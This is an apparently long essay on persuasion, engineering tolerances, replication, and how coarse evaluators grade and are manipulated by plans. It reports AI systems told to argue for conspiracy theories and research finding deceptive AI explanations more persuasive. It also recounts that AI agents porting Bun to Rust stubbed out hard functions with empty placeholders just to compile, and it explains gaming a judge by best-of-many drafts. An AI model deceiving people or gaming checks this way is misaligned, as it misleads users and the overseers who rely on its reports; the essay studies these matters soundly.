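On an optimistic reading, truth has a modest advantage in persuasion. True arguments win somewhat more often, produce more of the very large changes of mind, hold up when checked, and get shared more. These advantages could add up if people hear from many sources.

The pessimistic reading is that audiences mostly can't tell true claims from false ones, so accuracy depends on the speaker. In an early experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that an AI's deceptive explanations persuaded people more than its honest ones. Later work mostly doesn't support the claim that falsehood is more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both sets of conspiracy experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts,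 and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

To compare the two readings roughly, suppose a person hears a series of arguments about one question, half of them for the right answer. Whenever an argument contradicts their current view, they switch 81% of the time if it is true and 71% if it is false. In the long run they will be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If three-quarters of the arguments are false, they will be right only about 28% of the time. The advantage that Jones and colleagues measured for true arguments therefore matters much less than how often speakers tell the truth.

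Speakers differ a great deal in how willing they are to argue for a false claim. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Its listeners ended up with more accurate beliefs because of how its developer had built it.

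The optimistic reading fits best where people already know something about the subject and can hear the reasoning. It also depends on feedback that comes soon and is hard to dispute. Engineers often get such feedback, for example when a beam sags in a load test, but a voter who accepts a false figure about immigration may never learn that it was false.

A chance to check a claim helps only if people use it. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people a chatbot that made false health claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. As McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a small warning icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the claim. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

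Accurate help doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month, with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15%. The sample was small and some of the fall may reflect tiredness, but the participants showed no sign of having learned to judge news better without the chatbot.

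## How much precision does a working thing need?

Engineers decide how precise each part must be when they design it. A drawing might specify a shaft 20 millimetres wide, plus or minus 0.02, so any shaft between 19.98 and 20.02 millimetres will do. Engineers call this range a tolerance. A shaft outside it may jam or rattle, however good the rest of the machine is.

Parts that are each within tolerance can still produce too large an error when combined. In a stack of ten plates, each up to 0.1 millimetres too thick or too thin, the total thickness could be off by 1 millimetre. Random errors partly cancel, so the stack will usually be within about 0.3 millimetres of its intended thickness. But if a badly set machine cuts every plate too thick, the errors all add up.

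### When every step has to go right

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products that depend on many tasks, any of which can spoil the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the model is:

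expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × output if every task goes perfectly

Each q is the quality of one task, meaning the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does it. With 50 tasks at 99% quality, expected output is 61% of the maximum. At 97% it is 22%, so a drop of two percentage points in the quality of each task removes almost two-thirds of the output.

That 22% could describe a factory where 22% of the products are perfect and the rest are worthless, which is a conjunctive effect in the strict sense. It could also describe a factory where every product works but is worth 22% as much as a perfect one. Kremer's definition of quality covers both cases, and one of his examples is clothing with slight flaws, which sells at half price. So multiplying the qualities together doesn't imply that a single mistake makes a product worthless.

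In the model, quantity also can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Persuasion seems more flexible, since the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did well by making many claims, a fair number of which were wrong.

In the basic model, the quality of one task doesn't affect the quality of another. Gans and Goldfarb relax this assumption in *O-Ring Automation* by giving each worker a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others, so automating one task can change the quality of the whole job.

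Kremer supports the model with patterns in wages and national incomes, but doesn't measure what happens when individual steps go wrong. Attempts to copy working equipment test the effect of such errors more directly.

### A laser that nobody built from written instructions

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows a new kind of laser from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to others that wanted one. The TEA laser sends a short pulse of electricity across gas at ordinary air pressure. The current has to spread evenly through the gas, but it tends to collapse into a spark. The machine was fairly small and cheap, and someone who had already built one could make the simpler version in a few days.

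In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers, and he later visited five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even using unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser. People need less expertise to pass on a persuasive message, since the forecasts that non-experts retold in Graeber and colleagues' experiment kept most of their effect.

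Some gaps in the written sources were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. The failures therefore don't prove that a complete description was impossible.

But the inventors couldn't have written one at the time, because they didn't know which details mattered. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another realised, only because of previous experience, that a rival's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then considered unimportant. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, and they gave up without finding out why.

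The written description of the electrodes, the metal pieces that carry the current to the gas, was too strict. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which one laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. A builder who doesn't know which details matter has to treat them all as essential, so a machine with generous tolerances can seem to need great precision.

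Collins chose to study a new technology, before the necessary skills had become part of ordinary training, and warned that it was untypical. A later article on the laser was much more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. Even so, an American laboratory phoned the authors to check the tolerances before following it. In later research on measurements of sapphire, Collins (2001) again found that unwritten know-how accounted for some of the delay in repeating a result.

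### Experiments with missing instructions

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the 193 was described in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original researchers.

| Clarification needed | Experiments |
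|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A few points | 17 |
| Some | 77 |
| Moderate | 60 |
| Strong | 29 |
| Extreme | 10 |

Even the description of an experiment that needed only a few clarifications could omit the catalogue numbers of its chemicals and the density of its cells. The description of one that needed extreme clarification left out basic facts such as how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse. The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were not at all helpful or didn't reply.

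The team eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, fewer than planned, partly because instructions were missing. It also struggled to get data from the original experiments, and 67% of the protocols needed changes after laboratory work began, even though other scientists had already reviewed them.

These figures measure how incomplete the plans were, but not how many of the missing details mattered. The team wanted to repeat each experiment faithfully, following a protocol fixed in advance, so it couldn't adjust the cell density until the expected result appeared. For some details it used its own laboratory's standard practice. Some of those choices may have made no difference, like the banister rail, while others may have mattered as much as the transformer.

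### Random edits that do no harm

Software can work without being copied exactly, although a misplaced symbol can stop a program from running. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to 22 programs, including web servers and image software. Each edit deleted an instruction, copied it to another place or swapped it with another. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure was 21.2%.

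Weak tests could produce the same result by failing to detect damage. The researchers reduced this problem by editing only code that the tests ran. They also included four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, and 26.7% of the edited versions still passed. The average was 43.7% for ordinary production software, which had less complete tests. Weak tests may therefore account for some of the overall figure, but probably not most of it.

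To find out why some edits did no harm, the team examined 35 altered versions of one sorting program that had passed. All 35 still sorted numbers correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed between the numbers, and ten had changed internal values that never affected the answer. At least 29 of the 35 behaved differently from the original in some way, but the specification allowed those differences.

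Errors can also disappear before they reach a program's output. Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites research by Cho on radiation that flips single bits, the ones and zeros inside a computer. More than 80% of the flips had no detectable effect on what the program did. In *Dissipative Polynomials* (2021), Langdon, Petke and Clark attribute this robustness to the information that programs discard as they run. If a program only checks whether a customer is over 18, an error that changes the customer's age from 42 to 43 doesn't affect the result.

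However, Schulte and colleagues found that a single random edit to working code made the program fail at least one test 63% of the time, on average. Deleting one sentence from a long leaflet would rarely do comparable harm. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program that fails one test may still be useful, and nobody measured how useful the edited programs remained.

Damage also accumulates quickly. About 26% of single edits to one of the sorting programs were harmless. If every further edit had the same chance of being harmless, independently of the others, the program would still work after ten edits about once in 700,000 attempts. Yet Schulte and colleagues produced working versions of this program 250 edits away from the original, because they tested it after each edit, discarded the failures and continued from the versions that passed.

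### Spare strength and spare parts

Engineers leave room for error. If a beam has to carry 10 tonnes, they may design it to carry 20. If the beam turns out 30% weaker than designed, it can still carry 14 tonnes, which is enough for normal use.

Backup parts do something similar. Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators that each fail to start one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred.

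Backups give less protection against a mistake in the plan, because the mistake can affect every part built from it. If the plan for a generator has the fuel valve wrong, two generators built from it may both fail. Backups also give less protection against conditions that affect both parts at once. The joint that failed on Challenger had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold that morning had stiffened both.

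### Passing a strategy down a chain of people

Chains of people can pass on working methods as well as news. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which players collected points by making ten moves through a network. The obvious strategy, taking the best immediate reward each time, earned at most 2,000 points. Players could earn 2,650 by accepting three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each move earned 400, but people rarely found this strategy because they avoided the early losses.

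The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were AI programs that had discovered the better strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. Each player in the later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, watched replays of that player's moves and copied them.

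In nine of the 15 populations that started with AI players, some people in every later generation used the better strategy. In the other six, people learned it at first but later generations lost it. Among the 15 populations with only human players, one person discovered the strategy and four others learned it.

Populations that started with AI outscored the control populations, which had no AI, by about 405 points in the first generation that learned from it and by about 229 points three generations later. They kept 57% of their lead, although the later lead could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 407 points. The 57% is an average across populations, most of which kept the strategy to the end while the rest lost it completely. When people retell news, by contrast, they usually lose it detail by detail.

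The players had several advantages over people retelling a story. They could see which previous players had scored well, and 87% chose the best scorer available, so failed copies of the strategy mostly died out. They also practised what they had seen and got feedback. In computer simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues found that good strategies disappeared when they were hard to pass on, especially if learners couldn't easily tell who was doing well.

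The players also had a simple rule to preserve, "accept some losses early," which worked on most networks. Copying exact moves would have been useless because every network was different. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too complicated for people to learn and pass on.

### A rough plan can produce an exact machine

A finished thing can need more precision than its plan. The TEA laser needed a suitable transformer whether or not anyone wrote that down. A plan only has to specify what the builder can't find out in other ways, such as by trial and error.

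How much trial and error can help depends on when the builder can test and what a failure costs. Kremer considers a version of his model in which workers notice mistakes between stages and stop working on spoiled products. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if their work was good enough. Suppose a job has 30 steps and each step goes right 90% of the time:

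| When the builder can test | After a failure | Average steps of work per finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | Start again | 708 |
| After every step | Start again | 226 |
| After every step | Redo the failed step | 33 |

In every row, the product works only if all 30 steps are right. But a builder who can check and redo each step does only about 10% more work than one who never makes a mistake.

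A TEA laser was easy to test, since you could switch it on and see whether it worked, but if it failed, you couldn't tell which part was wrong. The British group with the apparently exact copy didn't know which step to change.

A large software project in 2026 had much more informative tests. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents translated 535,496 lines of code and got the result to pass its tests in 11 days. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI, estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool, which confirmed that the company was already using the Rust version.

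None of the first draft worked. Once the agents had sorted out how its parts depended on each other, the compiler, which turns code into a program that can run, listed about 16,000 errors and their locations. The agents worked from this list. They then ran Bun's existing tests, which made over a million checks on some systems. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Eventually every test passed, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

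The agents had the complete original program, a guide to translating it, and other AI agents reviewing each change. They also had tests that Bun's developers had spent years writing, which worked on the new version because they were in a separate language. Those tests already contained much of the precision that the first draft lacked, and the agents could recover it easily.

Tests catch only the errors they check for, so a wrong number in a plan can still cause a failure after a million checks. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing useful. The finished version had 19 known faults that the tests missed, all since fixed. One came from a stand-in value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real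 projects reached that limit.

Researchers also use AI to look for such gaps. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model reads a program's basic tests and writes a faulty version meant to pass them. A larger set of tests then shows whether the fault is real. Developers can close some of these gaps with better tests or, for certain properties, with formal proofs.

### When building is forgiving

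Builders most need every part to be right when the first real test is also the first use. An engineer can't put up a bridge 20 times to find out which drawing error matters, and nobody could replace a seal once Challenger had launched. The plan then has to be precise enough from the start, or the design needs enough spare strength to survive the errors. The pilot experiments with the network game suggest that long, exact sequences are also hard to pass on when people have to remember them.

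Building needs much less precision when the tolerances are wide, or when the builder can test often, find the fault and fix it without starting again. The evidence therefore only partly supports the hypothesis that building is conjunctive. Many finished things need nearly every important part to be right, but a builder with a good way to check the work can still make a working thing from a damaged plan.

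A builder with a smudged drawing of a pump knows that water is supposed to come out, and can check the finished pump against that. People who pass on a persuasive message usually have no such check. They can watch a listener's face and try another argument, but if they have only heard a garbled version, they may not know what the message was originally meant to make people believe.

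## Can a coarse evaluator grade engineering plans well?

A government choosing among ten dam designs can't build all ten to see which works best, so somebody has to grade the plans first, and may have time to read only a summary of each. Such a coarse evaluator will miss many details that matter to the builder. The grades can still be useful, depending on how large the errors are and what decision the grades support.

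### A score is worth plus error

A simple model splits a plan's score into two parts:

score = true worth + scoring error

True worth is how well the plan would turn out if someone carried it out. The scoring error is everything else that moves the score, such as a detail missing from the summary or a judge's taste for bold ideas. The model assumes the error is independent of worth, so a bad plan is as likely as a good one to be overrated. That assumption can fail if authors write their plans to raise the score.

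The correlation between score and worth measures how good the judge is. If that correlation is 0.5 and both scores and worth follow bell curves, differences in worth account for only a quarter of the variation in scores, and error accounts for the rest.

If this judge picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, the winning score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Half of that lead reflects real worth, so the chosen plan's worth will average about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. On a scale like IQ, a random pick would average 100, this judge's pick about 112 and a perfect judge's pick about 123. Given two plans, the judge would pick the better one two-thirds of the time.

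Several judges can do better by averaging their scores. If four judges like this one make independent errors, their average score has a correlation of 0.76 with worth, and the plan they pick from ten has an average worth of about 117. If all four read the same misleading summary, their errors will overlap and averaging will help less.

### Adding up a few features

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared people's overall judgements with a crude method that puts a few measurements on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. The crude method did better in all five comparisons.

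| What the judges predicted | Judges' correlation with the outcome | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients had neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| The value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 |

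Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rating several features of each and then the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a statistical formula based on the doctors' ratings of the features did.

The weights need little precision. If two features are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.8. Choosing relevant features and counting each in the right direction matters more.

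Dawes's closest example to an engineering decision is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Adding the ratings with equal weights identified a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury. The city council adopted it. But these bullets already existed, and a design that nobody has made is harder to rate.

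### Inventions and start-ups

Analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre graded inventions that were not yet on sale, rating each on 37 features, including how well it worked and how much the tooling would cost. A critical flaw usually led to one of the two lowest grades. If the analysts found few or no such flaws, they roughly added up the strengths and weaknesses. Their method resembles the mixed model, in which a few parts are essential and the rest each add a little.

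Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, followed up 559 inventions that the analysts had graded between 1989 and 1993. Only 60 of them, or 11%, reached the market.

| Grade | Inventions | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% |
| B: promising, but collect more data | 38 | 24% |
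| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% |

The analysts ranked the inventions well. If we pick at random one invention that reached the market and one that didn't, the one that reached the market has the better grade about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. The grades could have affected which inventions reached the market, because inventors saw them and might have given up after a bad one, but Åstebro and Koehler cite research suggesting that this effect was small.

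Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, found that a rule that counts an invention's good and bad features separately predicted 86% of outcomes in a later period. But always predicting failure would have been right for 89% of the 559 inventions, though it would not have helped anyone choose between them.

These analysts were also less coarse than a minister with a two-page brief. They spent five to seven hours on each invention, searching databases and comparing it with similar cases. Åstebro and Koehler then built a formula using only four of the 37 features. On the original inventions, 80.5% of its predictions were correct, against 78.9% of the analysts'. On inventions from 1994 to 2001, however, its accuracy was only 66%, while the analysts' was 81%, which suggests that a short checklist can stop working when conditions change.

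Experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had much less information to judge from. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, studied 652 start-up ideas submitted to the university's mentoring service. For each idea, about 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives read a short summary and said whether they wanted to work with the founders, whom they hadn't met. The founders never learned how many experts were interested, so the number couldn't encourage or discourage them.

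About 22% of the ideas eventually became businesses with regular sales. Ideas that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. The link was strong in research-intensive fields such as medical devices, energy and hardware, especially for ideas based on academic research or with a patent application. In consumer websites, business software and consumer products, the mentors had no detectable ability to predict which ideas would succeed. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, reports the same difference between fields, using 537 ventures and 251 experts.

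One possible reason is that a summary can describe the central technical idea of a medical device, while the success of a consumer app depends more on execution and taste. That would suggest that coarse evaluators can judge engineering plans, although the experts were predicting sales, not whether the device would work. The mentoring service's staff also wrote all the summaries in the same neutral style, so founders couldn't win interest by writing well.

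Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little experience of an industry. Scott and colleagues suggest that this was due to pooling many different people's views, as we would expect if some of their errors cancelled out.

### When reviewers disagree

Scientists who review grant applications often disagree about the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

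Discussion made grant reviewers agree with others on their own panel but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels after discussion, and −0.05 between panels, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A panel's confident consensus may therefore be a poor guide to what another panel would decide.

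Part of the problem was how reviewers turned their opinions into numbers. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A fixed rule for adding up weaknesses, of the kind Dawes recommended, could remove that difference, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about what the weaknesses were.

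The test was also unusually hard, because the reviewers had to separate excellent proposals from good ones. All the applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*.

In the scoring model, if two judges make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the square of each judge's correlation with worth. Two judges who each have a correlation of 0.5 with worth will have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. If removing the weaker plans halves the spread of worth but leaves the errors as large as before, each judge's correlation with worth falls to 0.28, and their correlation with each other falls to about 0.08. So reviewers who hardly agree about a set of good proposals might still be useful for separating good proposals from bad ones.

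In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyze 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a similar scale, the reliability of an application's average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder. They cite earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer, and calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

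In the scoring model, those single-reviewer figures correspond to correlations with worth of about 0.4 to 0.6, so the 0.5 in the worked example is not unrealistically low. It may even be too high, because reviewers can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared liking for fashionable topics. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European research grants, but agreement alone doesn't show that they were right. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that, in the United States, review scores poorly predict how much funded projects produce.

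### Good on paper

The most direct test is to grade plans, carry them out and grade the results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for research on language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The team randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who typically spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then graded the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

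| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher on every measure on paper but lower on every measure after researchers carried them out, although the later differences could have been due to chance when each idea is counted once. In terms of the scoring model, the errors depended on who wrote the plan. Judges overrated the AI's ideas as a group, and adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't have fixed that.

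The reviewers of the written ideas often gave credit for results that nobody had obtained. One wrote that an idea would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. After seeing the experiments, reviewers noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that didn't work very well. Some details had also been impossible from the start, including a plan to use part of a dataset that didn't exist.

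Within each group, overall scores before and after testing were also barely correlated (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones). With so few ideas, these figures are rough, and the true correlation for human ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 0.6. Reviewers' errors in the final scores would also make any real correlation look weaker. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust high marks for an untested idea.

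### Can AI forecast which ideas will work?

AI systems can learn from the results of past experiments to choose between research ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers, along with their test results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. They then had it predict which method in each of 1,585 new pairs had done better in experiments.

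The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order, so GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects inconsistency. In the scoring model, a judge who picks the better of two plans 77% of the time gives scores that correlate at about 0.75 with the plans' worth.

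On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system got 64% right. Groups of five human experts, deciding by majority vote, got 49%, no better than guessing. 45 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely. The system also got 64% right when it compared ideas from a set of 35 unpublished ones, some written by an AI, that researchers had carried out. This second result is a better guide to how it would do with new plans, since published papers tend to contain methods that worked.

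Smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used a similar set of pairs to train a model small enough to run cheaply. It got 77% right, and a version that explained its reasoning got 71%. GPT-5, without special training, got 61%. Both teams compared their systems with general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

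The systems read fairly detailed descriptions, including algorithms and mathematics where the papers gave them. Mule and colleagues had an AI write these descriptions from the original papers. When people checked the ones in the test set, about 4% were incomplete and about 8% contained mistakes. One left out a special formula that was part of the method. The team corrected or removed the faulty descriptions, but a minister reading an AI-written summary wouldn't be able to do that.

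### Does a reworded plan keep its grade?

A judge who responds to a plan's substance should give it the same grade after a faithful paraphrase. Mule and colleagues report that their models were robust to rewording and weren't misled by length or order. Wen and colleagues found that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference to their system's accuracy, though the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. They also tested pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, and the complexity often misled the human experts but not the system.

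These tests suggest that a trained AI judge doesn't need the exact wording, but it may still need the details, since a good paraphrase keeps those. Both systems also only had to pick a winner. Rewording could change a plan's grade on an absolute scale even if the order of the plans stayed the same.

AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six standard benchmarks. Most models' scores fell, but about 95% or more of the pairs of models stayed in the same order. This is only a loose parallel to grading plans, because the study changed the questions rather than the work being graded. Still, on the reworded questions, some models would have missed a pass mark set using the originals, while someone who only wanted the best model would usually have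 made the same choice.

### Choosing a plan and certifying one

A judge can choose the better of two plans without knowing whether either will work, but has to know that to certify one. Dawes defended crude scoring partly on the grounds that most social decisions are choices among options, such as which students to admit or where to put an airport. But picking the best of ten dam designs doesn't show that it is safe, because all ten may be unsafe.

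Suppose only one plan in ten would work, and the judge's scores again have a correlation of 0.5 with worth. The highest-scoring of ten plans then has about a 29% chance of working. This is nearly three times the chance for a random pick, but the chosen plan will still probably fail. Even a perfect judge could find a working plan only 65% of the time, because in the remaining cases none of the ten would work.

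The Canadian analysts had the same difficulty. They were good at telling successes from failures when comparing them directly, yet 103 of the 148 inventions they graded C or better never reached the market. Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts focused on each invention's merits and paid too little attention to how rarely inventions succeed. They recommend tying each grade to a success rate. An inventor with a C would then learn that about one in five such inventions reached the market, which is more honest than a recommendation alone but still doesn't guarantee success.

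If a summary omits essential parts of a plan, reading it more carefully can't show whether those parts are right. Suppose a plan has 20 essential parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and the summary describes ten of them. Before reading it, the judge should give the plan a 36% chance of working. If all ten described parts turn out to be right, the chance rises only to 60%, because any of the other ten could still be wrong. But if a rival plan's summary reveals a fatal fault, the judge can safely prefer the first plan.

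For the same reason, a coarse judge can often reject a plan more confidently than it can approve one. Only one of the 70 inventions graded E reached the market. Grant reviewers also agree more about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers judged whether applications deserved funding, and agreed on just over 80% of the poorer ones but only about a third of the best. This is partly because few applications scored well enough to count as fundable, so two reviewers could easily agree on a rejection.

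Where testing is cheap, a judge only needs to draw up a shortlist. Anyone who had tried to sell only the inventions graded C or better would have pursued about a quarter of the 559 and found 45 of the 60 successes. Engineers can likewise prototype the most promising pump designs. They can't test full-size dams this way, so someone has to check the chosen design in detail before construction starts.

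## Why can the same evaluator still be manipulated?

The scoring model so far assumes that errors are random, so they help good plans as often as bad ones. But an author who knows what raises the judge's scores can write a plan to include it, and then good average accuracy on honest plans gives much less protection.

### Choosing the scoring error

Suppose the true worth of plans has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Scores then have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with worth, as in the earlier examples. The highest score among ten honestly presented plans averages about 3.1. A bad plan with a worth of −1 needs about 4.1 points of scoring error in its favor to match that.

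An honest author would get that much credit by luck less than 1% of the time. If the author of the bad plan can add that credit deliberately, the plan beats the nine others about 56% of the time, compared with about 3% if its error were random. On average, the judge then does no better than picking a plan at random, even though nine of the ten authors are honest.

Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem. If one plan in a hundred has this deliberate boost, the correlation between score and worth falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. The manipulated plans have little effect on a correlation calculated over every plan, but they are among the few with the highest scores, from which the winner is chosen.

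A plan's author can manipulate the judge without knowing how it works. They can write many versions of the same bad plan, try each on a copy of the judge and submit the one that scores highest. If every version gets a fresh random error, 75 versions give an even chance of reaching 3.1 points. Real versions would share much of their error, so the author would need more of them, but an AI can write them with little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to make AI more persuasive, with one model choosing among at least 12 drafts.

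Adding judges helps only if different tricks fool them. When four judges make independent errors, luck affects their average score less, and the best of ten honest plans scores only about 2.0. A trick that fools only one judge needs about 12 points from that judge, but one that fools all four needs only 3.0 from each, down from the 4.1 it needed with a single judge.

### Credit for things that don't matter

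In *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (2008), Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer explain how a message can persuade people without telling them anything useful. In their model, people sort situations into broad categories and interpret a message the same way in every situation within a category. Their first example is a shampoo that Alberto Culver advertised with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle." The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman admitted that silk does nothing for hair. People like silky hair, and the economists suggest that people carried this positive association over to silk in shampoo, an effect the economists call transference.

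In the model, a coarse thinker's reaction to a message is a weighted average:

reaction = weight of this situation × what the message means here + weight of the similar situation × what it means there

Suppose a minister reads that a dam's control system uses "aerospace-grade" parts. The label would justify 10 extra points for an aircraft but none for this dam. If the minister treats both as advanced machinery and averages their scores, with a weight of 60% on dams and 40% on aircraft, the dam gets 4 undeserved points. The minister also undervalues relevant facts, because a feature that deserves 10 points in a dam and none in an aircraft gets only 6.

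A persuader can also change the category people put something in, which the economists call framing. The car rental firm Avis told customers, "We are number two. We try harder." Many people already knew Avis was smaller than Hertz, and the slogan made it easier for them to see it as an underdog instead of a loser. Similarly, calling an untested dam design a "pilot project" might lead a minister to judge it by the looser standards of an experiment.

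Advertisements show what sellers attempt, which may differ from what works. A 1994 experiment cited by Mullainathan and colleagues is better evidence. People preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after learning that this feature was irrelevant. Mullainathan and colleagues also found that shops charged an average of 73 cents more for a large pack of California "Burgundy" than for the same producer's plain red, although the "Burgundy" contained none of the grape used in real red Burgundy. They caution that the "Burgundy" might have been better for some other reason.

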